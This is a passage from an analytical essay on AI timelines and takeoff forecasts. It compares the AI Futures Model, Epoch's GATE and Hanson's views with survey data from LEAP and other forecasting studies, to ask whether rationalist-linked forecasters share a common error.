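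Erdil, who had moved to Google DeepMind by then, said on Patel's podcast that his median for full automation was 2040. He put the chance of a software-only intelligence explosion (the feedback loop running on a fixed stock of chips) at 10% to 20% over the next three years, because he thought the evidence for such a loop was too thin to justify more. Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Patel had expected a debate but found that they agreed on far more than he had thought, including that their probabilities were not hugely different and that the world needs a plan in either case.

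Three years earlier, Erdil's median was 2063, for a milestone that was if anything easier because it left out physical work. His median has since moved at least 23 years earlier, while Kokotajlo's is back where it was in 2023, so Erdil accounts for nearly all the narrowing between them. Erdil explained his earlier revision by citing revenue and mathematics, neither of which is an opinion he could have picked up from Kokotajlo. They still disagree widely about 2027. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, while Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and robots that fold laundry at about human speed.

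## Takeoff speed and what the rival models have in common

Kokotajlo and Erdil agreed on much in November 2026 but expected very different things of 2027 because they disagree about takeoff. Kokotajlo's group expects AI companies to automate their own research first and to speed up enormously as a result. Erdil and Barnett expect AI to spread through ordinary work first, with research speeding up along the way. Hanson doubts that any one company could pull that far ahead of the rest of the world.

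### A loop inside one company

The most detailed account of the software feedback loop is the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a simulation of the leading AI company. Its central quantity is effective compute (E), which is the computing power used in training (C) multiplied by the efficiency of the software (S):

E = C × S

A company can double its effective compute by using twice as many chips or by finding algorithms that need half as many. The simulation then runs in a circle:

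1. As effective compute grows, AI can do a larger share of the company's coding tasks.
2. AI and human coders together produce more code, though the tasks that AI can't do yet hold up the rest.
3. More code lets the company run more experiments, as far as its compute allows.
4. Someone has to choose the experiments and learn from the results. The model calls this skill research taste, and AI replaces the human researchers whose taste it surpasses.
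5. Experiments multiplied by taste give research effort (R), which raises software efficiency. That raises effective compute, and the circle starts again.

The last step follows an equation that economists first used for technological progress in general:

dS/dt = R × S^(1−β)

The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Each time software efficiency doubles, the company needs 2^β times as much research effort to keep improving at the same percentage rate.

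Automating coding can't drive this feedback loop for long, because a company with unlimited code soon runs short of compute for experiments. After the Automated Coder arrives, the model depends mostly on taste. If each doubling of effective compute produces m doublings of taste and the stock of chips is fixed, software improves at a percentage rate proportional to S^(m−β). When m is larger than β, progress keeps accelerating, which the group calls a taste-only singularity.

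With Lifland's median settings in the new model, if taste alone improved, each doubling of research speed would take 20% longer than the one before, so ten doublings would take about 26 times as long as the first. In the model behind *AI 2027*, each doubling took about 30% less time than the one before, so ten took about 3.2 times as long as the first. Doublings get shorter in 38% of the new model's runs, and in 17% they shorten at least as fast as in the old model.

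Runs without a singularity often reach superintelligence anyway, because the company keeps adding chips. The median run takes about five years to go from an Automated Coder to superintelligence, while Lifland expected about two years and Kokotajlo about a year and a half. Lifland shortens the model's estimate partly to account for the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy, which the model leaves out. That automation is a good part of Erdil and Barnett's account.

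Kokotajlo trusted the model less on takeoff than on timelines, and he didn't expect much evidence about takeoff within a year. In August 2026 the group added a step it had overlooked, the time a company needs to train a new model before it can benefit from better algorithms. This change made very fast takeoffs less likely in the group's forecast.

### A loop through the whole economy

Erdil and Barnett described their rival mechanism in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. They think automating the rest of the economy is worth more than automating research, though they grant that a technology that automated only research, and all of it, would probably add at least a few percentage points a year to economic growth. By their estimate, research spending explains only about 0.4 of the 1.9 percentage points by which US labour productivity grew each year between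 1988 and 2022, while extra capital per worker explains about half. The US also spends about twenty times as much on labour in general as on research labour, so a company selling AI workers can earn far more from ordinary jobs.

They also think that researchers are hard to automate. They judged that only 6 of the 14 tasks in a medical scientist's job can be done by abstract reasoning alone. The others require laboratory work, equipment or running complicated studies. An AI that could do all of that could already do most other jobs, so they expect waves of mass automation before research is fully automated. But a medical scientist is a poor stand-in for an AI researcher, who does nearly everything on a computer, and the software loop only requires automating AI research.

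In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) argued that AI researchers' work is much messier than writing code and reasoning about experiments. He also expected shortages of compute and data to stop a feedback loop of AI improving its own software, and he doubted that anyone understands software efficiency well enough to extrapolate it. He admitted that these arguments were "not very strong". He gave about a 10% chance that, at some point in the next decade, algorithmic progress would speed up tenfold for at least a few months while the stock of compute no more than doubled.

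Erdil also wrote that if his arguments failed, a software-only singularity had about a 50% chance of happening. Together the two figures imply that he gave his arguments roughly an 80% chance of holding. The AI Futures Project's 38% describes a somewhat different event, but it's lower than the chance Erdil gives if his arguments fail.

The loop that Erdil does find plausible runs through the whole economy. As AI does more of the world's ordinary work, output grows, and people reinvest the extra output in chips, data and everything else that AI development needs. This can only begin once AI has automated much of the economy, so Erdil sees it as a reason to expect very fast growth afterwards, but not to expect full automation much sooner.

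### How far labour can stand in for compute

If AI gave a company a vast number of extra researchers but no extra chips, the speedup in its research would depend on the elasticity of substitution, economists' measure of how easily one input replaces another. When the elasticity is 1 or more, output can grow without limit as long as one input keeps growing. When it is below 1, the scarce input eventually sets a ceiling on output.

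Erdil and Barnett knew of no good estimate for AI research, so they borrowed a figure of 0.7 from a study of labour and capital in US manufacturing. They wrote that a value this low would stop a software-only singularity before efficiency had improved even tenfold. The AI Futures Project's median setting works out at about 0.87. Thomas Kwa used 1 in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a simplified version of the AI Futures Model with 8 parameters instead of 33.

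The standard formula shows how much these numbers matter. Let L be research labour, C the compute for experiments and σ the elasticity, and for illustration give labour and compute equal weight:

Output = (½ L^ρ + ½ C^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Holding compute fixed and increasing only labour gives these results:

| Elasticity | Who uses it | Output with 100 times the labour | Output with unlimited labour |
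|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Erdil and Barnett | 3.7x | 5x |
| 0.87 | AI Futures Project | 6.8x | About 100x |
| 1 | Kwa | 10x | No limit |

The settings give results that differ by less than a factor of three when labour grows a hundredfold, but by far more when it grows beyond that. Kwa defends his choice partly because he expects the ratio of labour to compute to change only 10 to 100 times in the years that matter. So the elasticity probably matters moderately for when AI automates research and much more for what happens afterwards. The AI Futures Project is also very unsure of its own setting. Its 90% range for how much faster research would go with unlimited coding labour is 2x to about 200x, which easily includes the ceiling implied by Erdil and Barnett's figure.

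Research taste complicates the comparison. In the AI Futures Model, taste multiplies the value of every experiment, so it sits outside the formula and the ceiling doesn't limit it. Erdil and Barnett treat all thinking as one input that a shortage of compute can hold back. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog saw how much the model depends on taste and called it "a model of research taste explosion". The commenter argued that researchers acquire taste by watching experiments, and that it becomes outdated as the frontier moves. If so, a shortage of compute would slow the growth of taste as well. One of the authors replied that modelling this probably wouldn't change the results much, but neither gave numbers.

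Evidence from inside the companies hasn't settled the question either. Erdil and Barnett noted that programmers had been automating parts of their work for decades without an explosion of progress. That argument is weaker since METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. But a doubling is below every ceiling in the table, so it fits an elasticity of 0.7 as well as 1. The evidence could distinguish between the settings only if research sped up by more than about five times on a fixed stock of chips.

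### Epoch's GATE model

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous, puts the economy-wide loop into equations. In the model, a planner divides the world's output among consumption, chips, research and ordinary capital, aiming for the best possible consumption over time. Spending on chips and research increases effective compute. Some of that compute trains larger AI models, which can do more kinds of task, and the rest runs "digital workers" on the tasks AI can already do. Output grows, and the planner reinvests part of it.

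The technical paper, also called *GATE* (2025), links compute to automation with a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Let T be the effective compute at which AI can do every task. Let Δ, which the paper calls the FLOP gap, be the number of tenfold increases between the point where automation starts to rise and T. Between those two points, the share of tasks that AI can do is

f = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ T + Δ) / Δ

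where f₀ is the share at the start and C is the effective compute behind the largest model. If f₀ is 10% and the gap is 3, each tenfold increase in compute automates another 30% of tasks. If the gap is 6, it automates another 15%. Running a model for longer can make up for some missing training. In the paper's example, a hundredfold increase in running time is worth a tenfold increase in training compute.

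Several factors slow growth in GATE. Chips wear out, building them faster costs more per chip, and tasks complement each other, so the work people still do limits total output. Growth in the model is still explosive. Epoch reported that even on conservative settings, the world could gather enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades. Growth would run at 2 to 20 times the recent average of about 3% a year.

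Some of GATE's results are hard to believe. With default settings, the planner immediately allocates 20% of world output to AI, nearly $20 trillion a year, which Epoch AI calls unrealistic. The podcast *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* picked out another default result, world growth of 23% in 2027. Later simulations put the best investment in AI for 2025 at $25 trillion, which Epoch AI took partly as a sign that the world underinvests. But the model could as easily be missing something that makes real investors hesitate. Epoch AI says in its documentation that GATE's numbers are much less reliable than its broad patterns.

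### Hanson's many small innovations

Hanson's position is the oldest. In late 2008 he and Yudkowsky debated takeoff on Overcoming Bias, the blog they then shared. Yudkowsky argued that an AI able to improve its own design could go from below human ability to far above it within a single project, too quickly for anyone else to catch up. Hanson thought that building a powerful system takes many modest improvements, most of them made outside any one project, so no project could easily outgrow the rest of the world.

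Yudkowsky and Hanson also sorted history differently. Yudkowsky put natural selection, human brains and future AI at the top because they do the optimising. Improvements to those processes, such as writing and science, came second, and ordinary inventions like the light bulb came third. On this view, the arrival of AI resembles the arrival of brains, and past economic growth is a poor guide to what follows. In his 2024 public debate, Hanson still refused to separate the top two levels. He put culture alongside brains because humans had large brains for half a million years before growth took off, and what set them apart was copying one another's innovations. He added that it is hard for small parts of the world to grow much faster than the whole.

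The dispute is about how large innovations are and how much a project depends on the outside world. Thousands of small innovations average out to steady growth, while a single huge one could let one company grow much faster than the rest of the economy. The essay *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes Hanson's explanation that the economy's doubling time, now about fifteen years, has been fairly steady because innovations are "typically tiny compared to the world economy". His opponent in the 2024 debate answered that a superintelligent AI wouldn't need the outside world in this way, because an idea could spread from one part of the AI to another in under a millisecond. Hanson's view is also hard to test soon, because he allows that some places outgrow the rest for a time, so a few years of fast growth at Anthropic wouldn't refute him.

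Hanson gives the latest date of the forecasters, but he expects some of the fastest growth afterwards. He sees history as a series of growth modes (foraging, farming and industry), each much faster than the last. In the passages the essay quotes, he expects the next jump to come from an economy dominated by AI, perhaps in the form of brain emulations, or software copies of human brains. The transition would take about a decade, and a jump to a still faster mode might follow within a year or two.

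### Who accepts what

Critics could reasonably suspect that these camps agree on the big questions and argue about details. Three beliefs are good candidates for what they share, and the table adds the software loop for contrast.

| Claim | AI Futures Project | Erdil and Barnett | GATE | Hanson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute is the main driver of AI progress | Partly; software contributes more in most runs | Yes | Yes | No |
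| AI will eventually do nearly all work | Yes, by assumption | Yes | Yes, by assumption | Broadly, but perhaps not this century |
| Growth will go far above historical rates | Not modelled | Yes, perhaps tenfold or more | Yes, 2 to 20 times | Yes, in a new growth mode |
| AI research alone can set off a takeoff | Quite possibly | Unlikely | Not modelled separately | Very unlikely |

The forecasters differ in how much they rely on compute. Erdil and Barnett expect progress to come mainly from building more of it. Erdil checked his own forecast date by estimating that in twenty years AI chips could do about ten times as much computation as all human brains together. But in most of the AI Futures Project's runs, more than half of the progress towards AGI comes from software. Hanson extrapolates from AI's share of jobs and income instead. However, the AI Futures Project, Epoch and Kwa all measure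 AI's ability in effective compute.

The most solid common ground is the belief that AI will do nearly all work, but the models can't test it. GATE assumes that any task can be automated with enough compute. An optional setting lets the model's planner be uncertain about this, but the true share of tasks that can be automated still always reaches 100%. In the AI Futures Model, the curve for coding tasks levels off at 105% by default, a number Kwa found somewhat arbitrary. The group chose a ceiling above 100% because a lower one would leave some coding tasks that people always do better, which it considers unrealistic. Neither model can produce a run in which AI stays permanently stuck at 80% of tasks, so agreement between them is not evidence about whether that could happen.

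The AI Futures Project has no model of the economy, but it gives some weight to a simple extrapolation of AI revenue, which reaches $100 trillion a year around the end of 2031. Besiroglu and Erdil's podcast episode *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* carried the headline claim that the economy would double every year after AGI. Most economists forecast far slower growth. If they are right, all the rationalist-linked camps, including the sceptics, are wrong about growth.

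These beliefs don't imply a particular date. Hanson accepts both an AI-dominated economy and explosive growth, but his median for human-level AI is still about 2150. To explain why so many forecasts fall in the 2020s and 2030s, we have to look at the methods of the compute-based models, which Hanson doesn't share.

### Common ancestors

Those models belong to one family. In his report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson asked how long AI would take to go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them, and measured the gap in effective compute. Epoch coded his model and ran its simulations, according to Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*. GATE later incorporated his FLOP gap. The AI Futures Project traces its own model back through Davidson to Cotra's 2020 report. That model differs mainly in using benchmark trends to estimate the compute that AGI requires, whereas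 Cotra and Davidson compared AI with the human brain.

Even the equation for software progress is the same. GATE's version is

dS/dt = θ × I^λ × S^(1−φ)

where I is spending on software research and θ and λ are constants. Apart from the letters, this is the AI Futures Project's equation with money in place of research effort, and Kwa uses it too. The economist Charles Jones introduced this kind of equation in 1995 to describe the productivity of whole economies. If it describes AI software badly, it misleads the supporters of fast takeoff and the builders of GATE alike.

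People in each camp have doubts about this approach. Erdil complained that such models treat software efficiency as a multiplier that works equally well at every scale, though many important innovations work only at large scales. The GATE paper lists its use of a single measure as a limitation, since a change that makes AI cheaper differs from one that gives it new abilities. By August 2026 the AI Futures Project found a single number for training compute "increasingly fraught", and made Epoch's capability index the default display on its website. The change is mostly one of labels, because the website still calculates the index from effective compute, adding the same number of points for each tenfold increase.

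The models also all leave out data as a separate input. The GATE paper warns that this could make its automation dates too early, and Lifland thinks that including data would lengthen timelines a bit. Lifland and Erdil both correct for the omission by judgement, Erdil by much more. The models clearly share this error, and the forecasters know about it.

The models' dates are close together, as their common structure would suggest. The AI Futures Project reported that GATE gives AGI in 2034 on its median settings. Davidson's model gave 2040 when he built it and gives the late 2020s or early 2030s with newer data. Kwa's model puts 99% automation of AI research in 2032. Yet in the spring when Epoch published GATE, Erdil put the full automation of remote work around 2045. The spread between the camps seems to come more from how far people trust these models than from the models themselves.

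Kwa drew a more confident conclusion from a model that left out full automation, accelerating time horizons and research taste. He called the AI Futures Project's results "fairly robust to simplifications" and thought any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalled or people slowed it down. His simplified model does show that the result doesn't depend on the most exotic parts of the original. But he kept effective compute and the software equation, and he took his parameters from other timelines models and from asking around. He also set the elasticity at 1, which removed the bottleneck Erdil considers most important, so Erdil has little reason to find the result reassuring.

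### Shared data

The data also come from a small circle. The original AI Futures Model used METR's time horizons to estimate the compute an Automated Coder needs. Its forecast depends heavily on one setting, which controls whether each doubling of the horizon gets easier than the last. According to Kwa, changing that setting can move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049, a larger difference than that between most of the forecasters' predictions.

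Kokotajlo defends the accelerating version with a toy model. An AI starts a task with an advantage A over a person, but the person gains g more than the AI from each extra hour. The person catches up after A/g hours, which is the AI's time horizon. If A is 10 and g falls from 1 to 0.1, the horizon rises from 10 hours to 100, and when g reaches zero it becomes infinite. A physicist who commented on the group's blog objected that every real system has finite abilities, and suggested keeping the ordinary exponential with a lower threshold for the Automated Coder. Kokotajlo replied that this was reasonable and that the model allowed for it. Both curves fit the horizons METR has measured so far, so its data can't yet show which is right.

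Much of the remaining data comes from Epoch. The AI Futures Project took its revenue figures from an Epoch dataset, and Kwa matched his near-term growth in compute to Epoch's estimates. Relying on two organisations is less worrying because Epoch has compared their measurements. It found that its capability index and METR's time horizons both sped up during 2024, by 90% and 40% respectively. The two measures use different tests, so the comparison is a real check on the claim that progress accelerated, though not on how anyone extrapolates the acceleration.

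Some people have also had input into the models on both sides. Greenblatt reviewed GATE extensively for Epoch before its release. He was also one of two colleagues whose opinions led Kokotajlo to lengthen the doubling time of coding uplift in August. His private estimate of how much AI speeds up research helped Kokotajlo settle on a present-day uplift of 2x. A reviewer isn't responsible for a model's conclusions, and a good one removes errors, but if Greenblatt has a blind spot, it could survive in both models.

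### Three methods and one answer

In the same August update, Kokotajlo made the strongest claim of independence by any of these forecasters. He was "struck" that three ways of dating the Automated Coder, based on time horizons, coding uplift and revenue, had given "basically the same answer, independently". He said he had guessed the parameters without working out the dates in his head, and the agreement made him slightly more confident in his forecast.

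His claim has some merit. METR's tests, surveys of Anthropic's staff and company revenue are different kinds of measurement, and each could have given a different result. Setting the parameters before seeing the dates also guards against deliberate tuning. But the group conceded that its members might still have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, and that Lifland had seen the results of a simple version of the uplift method before choosing his uplift parameters.

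The methods share far more than the word "independently" suggests. Each one only sets how capable AI must be to count as an Automated Coder, and the AI Futures Project's full model supplies everything else, including compute growth, the equation for software and the effect of automation on research. An error in any of these would move all three dates in the same direction. Kokotajlo also guessed the parameters for all three methods, and he may well have chosen values that fit his long-held expectation that the Automated Coder would arrive within a few years.

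Kokotajlo counted the pace of events relative to *AI 2027* as a fourth sign of convergence. He estimated that the world was moving at about 75% of the scenario's speed, which put the Automated Coder in mid-2027. That comparison includes the group's estimates of how much AI speeds up software research, so it too rests partly on the forecasters' judgement. The uplift date also reflected other forecasters' opinions, because Kokotajlo had deferred to Lifland and Greenblatt on the doubling time.

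## How the spread compares with that of other groups

In 2023, Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil gave dates for the same milestone that were up to 36 years apart, and in November 2026 Kokotajlo and Erdil were still about 13 years apart. Whether that spread is wide depends on how much other people disagree on similar questions. Most of the evidence comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which asks AI specialists, economists, skilled forecasters and the public the same questions. Open Philanthropy, Epoch's main funder, paid for much of this work, so the comparison data also has a link to the network, though most of the respondents do not.

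### Experts differ more than professions do

The institute's main survey is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which began in June 2025. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report on its first three waves in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. They recruited 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. They also surveyed 1,400 members of the US public and 60 superforecasters, who are people with top records in forecasting tournaments, mostly on short-range questions about world events.

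On many questions each person gave a low, a middle and a high estimate, so the team could separate people's doubts about their own answers from their disagreement with each other:

Total variance = average of each forecaster's own variance + variance of the forecasters' central estimates

If one forecaster expects AGI in 2030 and another in 2050, each with a standard deviation of 10 years, each forecaster's own variance is 100. The variance between them is also 100, because their central estimates lie 10 years either side of 2040, so disagreement makes up half of the total. The split among LEAP's experts was almost the same, with 51% of the variation between experts and 49% within them. A quarter of them thought generative AI would assist with 9% or less of US work hours in 2030, while another quarter said 30% or more.

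The professions barely differed. Murphy and colleagues compared them in pairs on every question where a higher or lower answer clearly meant faster progress. Of 408 comparisons, 32 were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about 20. Economists were not reliably more sceptical than AI company staff, although some people had expected them to be. The subgroups are small, so the comparisons could miss modest differences. Superforecasters were indistinguishable from experts on 69% of these forecasts and expected less progress on 26%.

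LEAP first asked about AGI dates in its eighth wave, between 20 April and 11 May 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the survey defined AGI as a commercial system that beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Panellists estimated the probability that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and the year if so.

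The median expert put the chance that the panel agrees this century at 80% and, assuming it does, the year at 2050. Superforecasters also said 80%, with a median year of 2047. With the expert numbers, an overall probability of 50% requires a conditional probability of 62.5%, which straight-line interpolation puts around 2057. The institute also reports a range from 2039 to 2065, but this describes the typical expert's own uncertainty, not the spread between experts.

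The groups were further apart on a nearer milestone, the year when AI completes eight-hour software tasks with 80% success. The median forecast was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public. Superforecasters expected this milestone sooner than experts did, although a year earlier they had been more cautious than experts in most of the two groups' disagreements.

Wording can easily distort such comparisons, as LEAP's best-known early number shows. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported that experts gave a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out that panellists had instead predicted what share of the panel would choose the rapid scenario in 2030. A panellist who was certain that 30% would choose it would give the same answer as one whose best guess was 30%. The institute corrected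 its text, according to readers' comments under its *Introducing LEAP*. The spread of answers to that question therefore measures disagreement about a future vote, and only indirectly about AI.

### Growth forecasts

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed five groups about the US economy for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) working paper. The final sample had 69 economists, 27 AI company staff, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Participants needed about eight hours on average, which probably explains why only about 3% of the experts contacted finished.

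The median forecast for annual growth in the five years to 2030 was about 2.5% in every group. For the late 2040s, the median ranged from 2.5% among economists and superforecasters to 3% among the AI specialists. Barnett's forecast is well outside that range, since he expected growth above 5% by 2040 at the latest. Erdil's may fall within it, because his median date for 5% growth was 2055 to 2060.

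Karger and colleagues also asked what would happen if AI surpassed people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. In that case, economists expected growth of 3.5% in the late 2040s, superforecasters 4% and AI specialists 5.3%. The median economist gave a 10% chance of growth above 7%. Barnett was 70% to 80% sure that AI as good as humans at everything would bring growth of 30%. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of explosive growth by 2100 at roughly even if AI can broadly replace human labour. That condition is stronger than the survey's scenario, but it can hardly explain the whole difference. On the economic effects of very capable AI, Epoch's supposed opposites are closer to each other than either is to most economists.

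The study's variance decomposition helps to explain why. The team split the variation in economists' forecasts for 2030 growth by forecaster and by AI scenario, treating rapid progress as one scenario and slow or moderate progress as the other:

| Source of variation | Share of total |
|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
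| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

Disagreement among the economists makes up only about 16% of the total uncertainty, far less than the 51% in LEAP, because each economist was so unsure. Nearly all of that disagreement is about what capable AI would do to the economy rather than how capable AI will be. The rationalist-linked forecasters disagree mostly about when highly capable AI will arrive and how fast it will improve. Comparing dates alone therefore captures their main disagreement but misses the economists'.

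The decomposition has weaknesses, some of which Karger and colleagues acknowledge. Two people who both imagine the "rapid" scenario may picture different AI, and some of what looks like disagreement about economics would then be disagreement about technology. The team capped growth forecasts at 10% so that extreme answers would not dominate the variance. Some AI specialists had forecast far more, as Barnett does, and the cap trims those forecasts. The survey also displayed historical data prominently, which may have anchored people to the past.

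### Researchers, superforecasters and a long argument

AI Impacts, where Kokotajlo once worked, produced the best-known survey of AI researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). According to Karger and colleagues, its 2,778 respondents gave a median estimate of 2047 for AI that outperforms humans at all tasks, and they disagreed substantially.

That is close to LEAP's 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, though the questions and years differ. The three-year gap between LEAP's two groups isn't comparable to the 36 years between Kokotajlo and Erdil, because the median of a large group smooths out most individual quirks. Any three people will therefore usually look more diverse than three group medians.

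The outside medians are more useful for showing whether the rationalist-linked forecasters expect earlier or later dates than other groups do. In 2023 Kokotajlo and Cotra gave earlier dates than the AI researchers, while Erdil gave a later one, 2063. By November 2026 Erdil's median was 2040 for a milestone at least as hard as LEAP's, so his forecast too was earlier than the typical LEAP expert's. Of the four forecasters, only Hanson now gives a later date. However, the LEAP experts answered before METR's report on Anthropic and may have changed their forecasts since.

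An older comparison comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months forecasting risks to humanity and trying to persuade each other. They stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October, a month before ChatGPT's release. Rose Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, later put some of their answers into Epoch's Direct Approach, a model that uses scaling trends to estimate how much compute transformative AI needs. The median arrival year was 2036 with Epoch's default inputs, 2052 with the experts' and 2065 with the superforecasters'.

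The biggest cause of the gap was the assumed annual growth in spending on the largest training runs, which Epoch put at 34% to 91% and the superforecasters at 6% to 11%. Epoch had newer research, and its defaults were extrapolations of trends, not its staff's considered views.

Even 2065 was much earlier than the superforecasters themselves expected. With their inputs, the model gave a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070, defined here as world output growing more than 15% in a year. When the organisers asked them directly, their median was 3.75%. For the experts, the model gave 65%, and their direct answer was 16%. The two groups' dates were therefore only 13 years apart under the shared model, but the probabilities they gave directly differed about fourfold. Erdil's disagreement with Cotra was similar, since he would have accepted her date if he had trusted her kind of model.

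An eight-week follow-up in April and May 2023 brought together people who disagreed about AI risk. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the sceptical side had nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The concerned side had eleven domain experts, referred by staff at Open Philanthropy and others in effective altruism. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

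The two groups barely converged. The sceptics' median chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's went from 25% to 20%. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main cause of their disagreement. One of the best short-term tests they found, whether evaluators would by 2030 discover dangerous abilities such as evading shutdown, was expected to close only about 5% of the gap.

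The sceptics and the concerned group almost agreed on whether powerful AI, meaning AI that beats humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, would exist by 2100. The sceptics put the probability at 90% and the concerned group at 88%. They disagreed far more about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median date was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Hanson's median of 2150 for human-level AI makes him more doubtful than either group that it will arrive this century.

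The Forecasting Research Institute chose these participants because they disagreed, so the gap between them doesn't measure how far apart the two communities are on average. The study does bear on the homogeneity critique, though, because a highly informative question for both sides was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. People evidently treated their circle's opinion as evidence. That is reasonable if the circle is well informed, but it becomes circular if everyone in it is doing the same.

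### When nobody records community ties

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, lists framing, selection and anchoring among the limitations of expert surveys. Selection and the choice of comparison groups matter most for the charge that rationalist-linked forecasters think alike. Karger's team grouped people by profession. LEAP's policy group includes staff from Epoch and GovAI as well as from Brookings and AI Now.

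Comparing professions could hide a large difference between communities. Suppose that in every profession, 28% of people belong to a community that gives some outcome a 40% probability, and the rest give it 20%. Every profession then averages 25.6%, so a researcher comparing professions would find no difference, even though the community's estimate is twice everyone else's.

LEAP is an exception, because its organisers did record ties to effective altruism. Murphy and colleagues found such ties among 28% of respondents but only 14% of the people they had invited. When they gave respondents with these ties less weight, reducing their share to 12%, the overall results hardly changed.

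That is reassuring about LEAP's averages, but it is a weak test of whether the community thinks differently. Cutting a group's share by 16 percentage points moves the average by only 16% of the gap between that group and everyone else. If its members' forecasts were 10 percentage points higher than everyone else's, the average would fall by 1.6 points, which is easy to overlook. Comparing the spread among the tagged respondents with the spread among the others would be much more informative.

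*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) separated people who work in AI safety from those in academia and industry. It had only 111 participants, and its author warned that experts already interested in safety may have been more likely to respond. Working in AI safety is also a poor proxy for membership in the rationalist community. Neither Erdil nor Hanson, for example, is known mainly for safety research.

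### Who belongs to the group

The size of the rationalist-linked spread depends heavily on whether Hanson and Erdil are included. The table shows the range of medians for each choice. The 2023 column uses the dates that Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil gave for remote work. The 2026 column uses the AI Futures Project's date for a Superhuman AI Researcher and Erdil's date for full automation. Full automation is a harder milestone, so this comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap. Both columns use the same figure for Hanson, from about 2022.

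| Forecasters included | November 2023 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2027 to 2150 (123 years) | 2027 to 2150 (123 years) |
| Everyone except Hanson | 2027 to 2063 (36 years) | 2027 to 2040 (13 years) |
| Everyone except Erdil | 2027 to 2150 (123 years) | 2027 to 2150 (123 years) |
| Neither Hanson nor Erdil | 2027 to 2036 (9 years) | All 2027 |

Removing only Erdil does not change the spread, but removing both Erdil and Hanson leaves almost none in 2026. Removing Hanson also moves the centre earlier. In 2023 the midpoint of the four medians was about 2050, close to the current forecast of LEAP's experts, but without Hanson the middle forecast was Cotra's 2036.

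LEAP's data give a rough estimate of how much spread to expect among ordinary experts. The typical panellist's middle 50% range for the date of AGI was 26 years wide. Across the first three waves, the spread between experts' forecasts was about as wide as the typical expert's own uncertainty. If that also holds for AGI dates, and the experts' medians follow a bell curve, those medians have a standard deviation of about 19 years. The medians of three experts picked at random would then span about 33 years on average, and those of four would span about 40.

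By this measure the three forecasters of 2023 disagreed about as much as three random experts would. Adding Hanson makes the spread three times as wide as expected. Without him, the 13-year spread of November 2026 is well under half of what three random experts would show. The benchmark is crude, partly because LEAP's dates assume AGI before 2100, so they could not include a median of 2150. Podcasts and debates also favour guests who disagree, which probably makes the rationalist-linked group look more varied than it is.

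A critic can make the spread disappear by treating anyone who dissents as having left the community. If the community consists of people who hold what Williams calls the superintelligence perspective, its members agree by definition. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu would be easy to exclude because they no longer work at Epoch, but they did much of the work behind their long timelines there, with money from the same funders, so excluding them discards the best evidence of disagreement the network has produced.

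Defenders of the group can also bias the comparison the other way, by defining the group broadly enough to include someone distant from it. Hanson shares the community's history, but he uses none of its compute models and gave his date before the coding agents of 2026. It is fair to count him but not to rest the case for diversity on him, because the range shrinks from 123 years to 13 without him.

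One safeguard is to decide who belongs to the group before looking at anyone's forecast, based on ties rather than opinions. LEAP's criteria come close to this. Murphy and colleagues used a deliberately broad definition, counting anyone who publicly endorsed effective altruism or identified with it, anyone whose work focused on AI safety or existential risk, and anyone who had ever had funding ties to the movement, personally or through an employer. Taken literally, the funding criterion would cover almost any expert who answered the survey, because Open Philanthropy helped to fund LEAP and LEAP pays its experts $2,000 a year.

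Under a sensible reading of those criteria, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu belong to the group because of Epoch's grants, wherever they work now. Hanson's membership would depend on whether he or George Mason University had ever taken such money. A rule based on shared history would include him before almost anyone else.

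## What a wide spread can and cannot show about shared error

However one decides who belongs to the group, its spread is only loosely connected to its shared error, as a little algebra shows. Suppose forecaster i predicts that AI will reach a milestone in year x_i, and it actually does so in year T. The forecaster's error has two parts:

x_i − T = S + P_i

S is the shared part, which is the same for everyone. P_i is the personal part, which differs from person to person and averages out to about zero across a large group. Subtracting one forecaster's error from another's removes both S and T:

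x_i − x_j = P_i − P_j

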